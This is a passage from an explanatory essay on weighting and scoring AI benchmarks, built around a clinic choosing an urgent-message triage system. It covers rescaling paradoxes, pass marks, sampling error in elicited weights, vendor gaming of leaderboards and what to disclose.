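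This matters when some groups answer more carefully than others. If the clinic uses the ranges in the table and the exponential function, misses get 1.9 times the weight of false alarms. If a second group has the same preferences but its less careful answers halve its ranges, the ratio falls to 1.4. The function that keeps positive utilities unchanged gives a ratio of 2.9 for both groups.

H-Bench also lets measures influence one another before it applies the weights. If half of each measure's value is added to the other, weights of 60 and 1 become effective weights of 60.5 and 31, a ratio of about 2 to 1. A group that had asked for W = 60 would then get a benchmark that uses a W of about 2. Leaving this adjustment out preserves the ratio the group asked for.

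Finally, H-Bench updates its weights over time:

new weight = old weight + η × [λ_T × technical signal + λ_H × (g(latest utility) − old weight)]

Here η sets the size of each step, and λ_T and λ_H set the influence of the technical signal and of the latest survey. Without the technical signal, the weight moves part of the way towards the new answers each time. Suppose the clinic applied this to W itself, moving it a quarter of the way in each round. If W had been 40 and a new survey gave 100, the benchmark would use 55 in the next round and about 66 in the one after. It would still rank system B first in the next round, although the latest answers favour A. This smoothing limits the effect of one noisy survey, but the sampling error of the two surveys would be a better guide to how far to move the weight.

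The technical signal is harder to defend. Waggoner suggests basing it on how much a system's scores vary between measures. The formula then takes weight away from the measures on which the system does better than its own average. System A has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 80%, so the update would shift weight from misses to false alarms merely because A is good at finding urgent messages. The shift also persists after people's preferences stop changing. Unless the weight reaches a bound, it converges to g(u) + (λ_T/λ_H) × technical signal, which differs from what people asked for whenever the signal isn't zero. A benchmark meant to represent stakeholders should set λ_T to zero.

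### What a weight means after rescaling

Measures come in different units, so benchmarks often rescale them before adding them up. A common method, which Komarla and Szymanski use to select a model, gives the best candidate on each measure a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Each measure's weight then applies to the gap between the best and worst candidates, which can change when someone enters another system.

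The clinic's misses range from 1 to 6 and its false alarms from 28.5 to 190. If both measures have equal weights, 5 misses count as much as 161.5 false alarms, so the implied W is 161.5 ÷ 5, or 32.3. Now suppose the clinic adds a system that nobody would buy, either G, with 20 misses and 190 false alarms, or H, with 6 misses and 600 false alarms:

| Candidates | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Implied W | Winner |
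|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 32.3 | B |
| A, B, C and G | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 8.5 | C |
| A, B, C and H | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 114.3 | A |

The weights are equal in every row and the results of A, B and C never change, but adding a useless candidate is enough to make any of the three win. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces this kind of problem to Belton and Gear, who showed in 1983 that adding an option could reverse the ranking of existing ones in a widely used decision method.

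The effect can also be large in real evaluations. Komarla and Szymanski compared 11 model configurations. The winner scored 0.34 points higher than the same model with extended reasoning switched off, although it took 15 seconds longer per report and cost about two cents more. Those differences looked small next to the slowest candidate, which took 274 seconds. If the four configurations from that candidate's model family had been left out, the slowest remaining candidate would have taken 96 seconds, and the winner's lead would have shrunk to roughly 0.1 points, assuming the quality scales stayed the same.

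Siraj and Barbati rescale in the same way but explain how rescaling affects the weights, and they recommend setting weights separately for each type of task. In one of their examples, three models take 219, 230 and 560 seconds per completed task, and score 1, 0.97 and 0 for time. If the slowest model were removed, the second model's score would fall from 0.97 to 0, although it is only 11 seconds slower than the first.

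The clinic can avoid all this by not rescaling. It can count errors and multiply the misses by W, so that the weight means the same thing whichever systems take part. If people can't easily trade the measures in a benchmark one for one, the benchmark could fix the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0 and 10 misses, and elicit weights for those intervals.

### Ranking by range of W

The clinic can publish each system's misses and false alarms, and the values of W at which the best choice changes, instead of one overall ranking. If it also requires systems to miss at most 8% of urgent messages, System C is excluded because it misses 12%.

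| W | Best of A, B and C | Best after the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15.8 | C | B |
| 15.8 to 57 | B | B |
| Above 57 | A | A |

This makes elicitation much easier. Without a pass mark, the clinic only has to place each group in one of three ranges. With a pass mark, there are only two ranges, and the clinic can separate them with a single question, which is whether people would accept 114 more false alarms per 1,000 messages to avoid 2 misses. It no longer matters whether a patient's W is 100 or 10,000, because both fall in the top range. A non-trader, whose W a tipping-point test can't measure, clearly belongs there too.

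The pass mark also removes one of the clinic's disagreements. The nurses, with a W of 12, preferred C. With C excluded, their best remaining option is B, which the managers already wanted. The patients, with a W of 300, still prefer A, so the clinic still needs a rule for combining the groups' preferences, but the dispute is now only between A and B.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a similar approach with more than two measures. It uses a few of each person's comparisons to rule out weights that contradict their choices, which leaves a range of possible weights rather than one exact set. With at most four comparisons each, the method found a usable range for 78 of 80 evaluators and flagged the other two because no weights fitted their answers. If one system wins under all the weights in a person's remaining range, that person doesn't need to answer any more questions.

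A benchmark should also report sensitivity and specificity, so that clinics with a different share of urgent messages can work out their own counts and switch points. It should also state how much statistical confidence in a system's miss rate is required for a pass. A test on 1,000 messages includes only about 50 urgent ones. If B missed 3 of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 8%, the clinic would need to see a 6% miss rate on about 550 urgent messages. It could collect extra urgent messages for the test instead of waiting for that many to arrive among 11,000 messages, as long as it doesn't calculate the false alarms per 1,000 from that artificial mix.

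### Does the score settle the decision?

If the benchmark reported only accuracy, B, with 3 misses and 76 false alarms, would score 92.1%, the same as a system with 40 misses and 39 false alarms. B meets the clinic's pass mark, but the other system misses 80% of urgent messages.

Mansouri and Arai (2026) turn this into a general test in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. A benchmark is complete for a decision if any two candidates with the same published results call for the same action. If two such candidates call for different actions, recalculating the published results won't help, and someone has to measure something else. By this test, accuracy is incomplete for the clinic's choice. Counts of misses and false alarms are complete for choosing among systems by W, but not for a decision that also depends on how the system handles different languages.

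They applied the test to several public datasets, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one, the published evidence was a chemical's results on seven toxicity tests, and the decision depended on an eighth. Although 97.9% of cases were ambiguous, a rule that followed the majority of chemicals with the same seven results was wrong for only 1.19% of new ones. Running the eighth test on the ambiguous cases cut the error rate to 0.027%, which was worthwhile only if each test cost less than about 1.2% as much as a wrong decision. In a materials dataset, the extra measurement cut the error rate from 20.3% to 0.128%, and was worthwhile if it cost up to about 21% as much as a wrong decision.

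Whether a benchmark is good enough therefore depends on the share of ambiguous cases, how often the best guess is wrong, and how bad the mistakes are. The two break-even figures treat both kinds of error as equally bad, but Mansouri and Arai also give a version for when one is worse than the other, and it can use W directly. Suppose nurses check 100 unflagged messages and find 2 that the system missed, and each check is as much trouble as a false alarm. That is 50 checks for each missed message found, so the checks are worthwhile for anyone whose W is above 50.

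They recommend that a benchmark report state which action its score supports, how many cases it leaves undecided, and what it would take to resolve them. For the clinic, the most important gap is probably alert fatigue. No test set can show whether nurses will still open flagged messages promptly after three months of A's false alarms, so the report should state that only a trial can settle this.

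### Keeping preferences out, or building them in

A benchmark can publish plain error counts and let buyers apply their own W, or it can build a W into the score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), a theoretical paper, examines the related choice of whether developers should train a model to weigh some errors more heavily, or train it to estimate probabilities and apply preferences afterwards.

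Suppose a well-trained model can sort messages into two equal groups, with a 1% and a 7% chance of being urgent. A nurse with W = 19 has an action threshold of 5%, so she flags the second group. If the developer instead builds how bad each error is into the training, the model may learn to separate the messages less sharply, into groups with a 3.5% and a 4.5% chance of being urgent. The nurse would now flag neither, and no cut-off can recover the distinction the model failed to learn. Gans proves that, under certain assumptions, training without preferences is at least as good for every later decision. One assumption is that building in preferences reduces the model's gain from learning finer distinctions. The paper shows that some common ways of weighting errors can break this assumption, so the result isn't universal.

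The theorem concerns training, and scoring a finished system can't make it less informed. But a buyer can't recover the number of misses and false alarms from a weighted score. At W = 60, a score of 250 could mean 1 miss and 190 false alarms, or 4 misses and 10 false alarms. Someone with a W of 10 would much prefer the second system but couldn't tell the two apart by their scores. Publishing the counts lets clinics with different patients use the same test, and nobody has to repeat it when opinions change. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes an interface that lets people choose and weight types of prompt on a language-model leaderboard and see how the ranking changes. In a small qualitative study, this seemed to make the evaluation more transparent.

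The best argument for building preferences into a benchmark is that many people won't apply their own preferences correctly. Gans cites research on radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system but often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. In an extension of Gans's model, using detailed information takes effort, so a simpler output is better when the effort it saves is worth more than the information it loses. A busy manager who faces a table of errors may well use accuracy instead.

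Two other arguments support the same conclusion. A buyer who chooses the weights after seeing the results can pick ones that favour a preferred vendor. Developers also tend to work on whatever a leaderboard rewards, so a ranking based on patients' answers might encourage them to reduce misses.

Some benchmarks already use preferences in their scores. *WebCoderBench* (2026), which tests how well models build web applications, takes its weights from an internal survey with an industrial partner. It uses the Borda count, which gives each measure points for its position in people's rankings. But such rankings don't show how much of one measure people would give up for more of another. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses preferences between whole models to learn a weight for each test question, so that the benchmark's ranking of models is similar to the one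 people's preferences imply. That could make an existing test more relevant, but a clinic couldn't use the question weights to work out how many false alarms its patients would accept.

The clinic's benchmark can show a default ranking based on the measured W, with the error counts and switch points beside it. Readers in a hurry can use the ranking, and anyone who disagrees with it can use the counts and switch points to work out their own. Gans similarly notes that a simple display, such as a few risk bands, can save users effort without making the underlying model less informative.

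### Sampling error in the weights

A measured W is estimated from a sample, and because it is a ratio, its uncertainty can be large. The clinic's choice experiment gave a W of 95. Suppose the standard errors are 0.02 for the misses coefficient of −0.10 and 0.006 for the false alarms coefficient of −0.02. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for W runs from about 48 to 242. This interval includes the switch point of 57, so A is best at the estimated W, but B could still be better. With four times as many respondents, the interval would narrow to about 68 to 140, and A would be best at every value in it.

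It may be cheaper to ask every respondent the decisive comparison. If 62% of 200 randomly chosen patients would accept 114 extra false alarms to avoid 2 misses, the 95% interval for that share is about 55% to 69%, so the median patient's W is very likely above 57. But the answer applies only to this switch point, whereas an estimate of W also helps with future systems.

The clinic should report whether the winner changes within the interval. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking tasks, reports a similar check. At least four experienced bankers had to agree on each task's criteria and their weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. The benchmark's developers then recalculated the results with other scales, such as 1, 9, 25 and 100, and tripled the weight of one category at a time. The ranking stayed fairly stable, so the exact weights probably don't matter much for those models.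 The check doesn't show that the bankers' clients would have chosen similar weights.

### Gaming

Publishing the scoring rule lets vendors know what to aim for, and some of their responses are desirable. For example, C's vendor might lower the system's cut-off until it misses only 4 of 50 urgent messages, which is the kind of improvement the pass mark is meant to encourage. But a vendor could also train its system on the test messages, which can raise the score without improving the system. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates the smallest share of a benchmark's tasks that a model would have to train on specifically to reach first place. Under all four ways of combining scores that it examines, models with higher average scores tended to need a smaller share, so the temptation is greatest for vendors already close to the top. The clinic should publish the rule but keep the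 messages private and replace them from time to time.

Vendors can also exploit a rule that makes a system's score depend on the other entries. Under the rescaling described above, A's vendor could win by entering system H, and C's vendor by entering system G. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies a similar weakness in leaderboards that rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Including one family of models could move an unrelated model by one to four places, and 42% of models gained at least one place because of a single other model. A score based on error counts and a fixed W prevents this because other entries cannot affect it.

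### When to ask again

Some new systems can be judged without a new survey. Suppose a vendor offers one with 1 miss and 60 false alarms. It has fewer false alarms than either A or B and no more misses, so every group should prefer it to both, and patients and managers would no longer disagree. But if the new system has 0.5 misses and 250 false alarms, choosing it over A means accepting 120 extra false alarms per miss avoided. A patient whose W is known only to be above 57 might prefer either system, so the clinic has to ask about the new switch point.

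The clinic should also ask again if the consequences of an error change. If a redesigned screen lets nurses dismiss a false alarm in five seconds instead of two minutes, they will probably accept many more false alarms. If only the share of urgent messages changes, the clinic can keep its measured W and recalculate the switch points.

Pass marks also need review as systems improve. If every system on the market misses fewer than 3% of urgent messages, a limit of 8% no longer excludes any of them, and patients who accepted that limit when the alternatives were worse may want a stricter one. Each change should produce a new version of the benchmark. Komarla and Szymanski point out that scores are comparable between versions only for measures that stayed the same. Publishing the old systems' results under the new rules too would help readers avoid mistaking a change in the weights for an improvement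 in the technology.

### What to disclose

The clinic could publish its choices in a short table:

| Item | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which message system to install at a clinic where 5% of messages are urgent |
| Results | Misses and false alarms for each system, with sampling error, overall and by language |
| Pass mark | At most 8% of urgent messages missed; who set it, and when |
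| Trade-off rates | W for each group, with its interval, the questions and the number of people who answered |
| Source of the profiles | Measured, assumed, drawn at random or produced by a language model |
| Combining the groups | The rule and each group's share |
| Switch point | B is best below W = 57 and A above it |
| Still open | Whether nurses keep opening flagged messages promptly |
| Version | Date, and what has changed since the last one |

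Komarla and Szymanski require teams to record their reasons as well as their choices. In their case study, the team gave one measure, how well a draft compared different statistical methods, five times the weight of any other because it had scored worst in the previous round. The measure's score then rose by 0.05 according to the AI judge and fell by 0.02 according to human experts, whose ratings hardly agreed with one another. Because the card includes both the reason and the results, readers can see that the heavier weight had achieved little and that it reflected the developers' priorities for improvement, not a survey of the lawyers or defendants who would depend on the drafts. Weights can legitimately come from either source, but the two justify different claims.

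Benchmark developers should be equally open about where the profiles come from. A W of 60 looks the same in a formula whether it came from 400 patients or from a language model. Developers should therefore label simulated values wherever the ranking appears, and show there how the ranking would change if those values were wrong.

Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that the lawyers their system serves could not easily read one of their cards. The clinic's patients would need something even simpler, such as "Out of every 50 urgent messages, this system misses about 3. We asked 400 patients and 20 nurses before choosing it."
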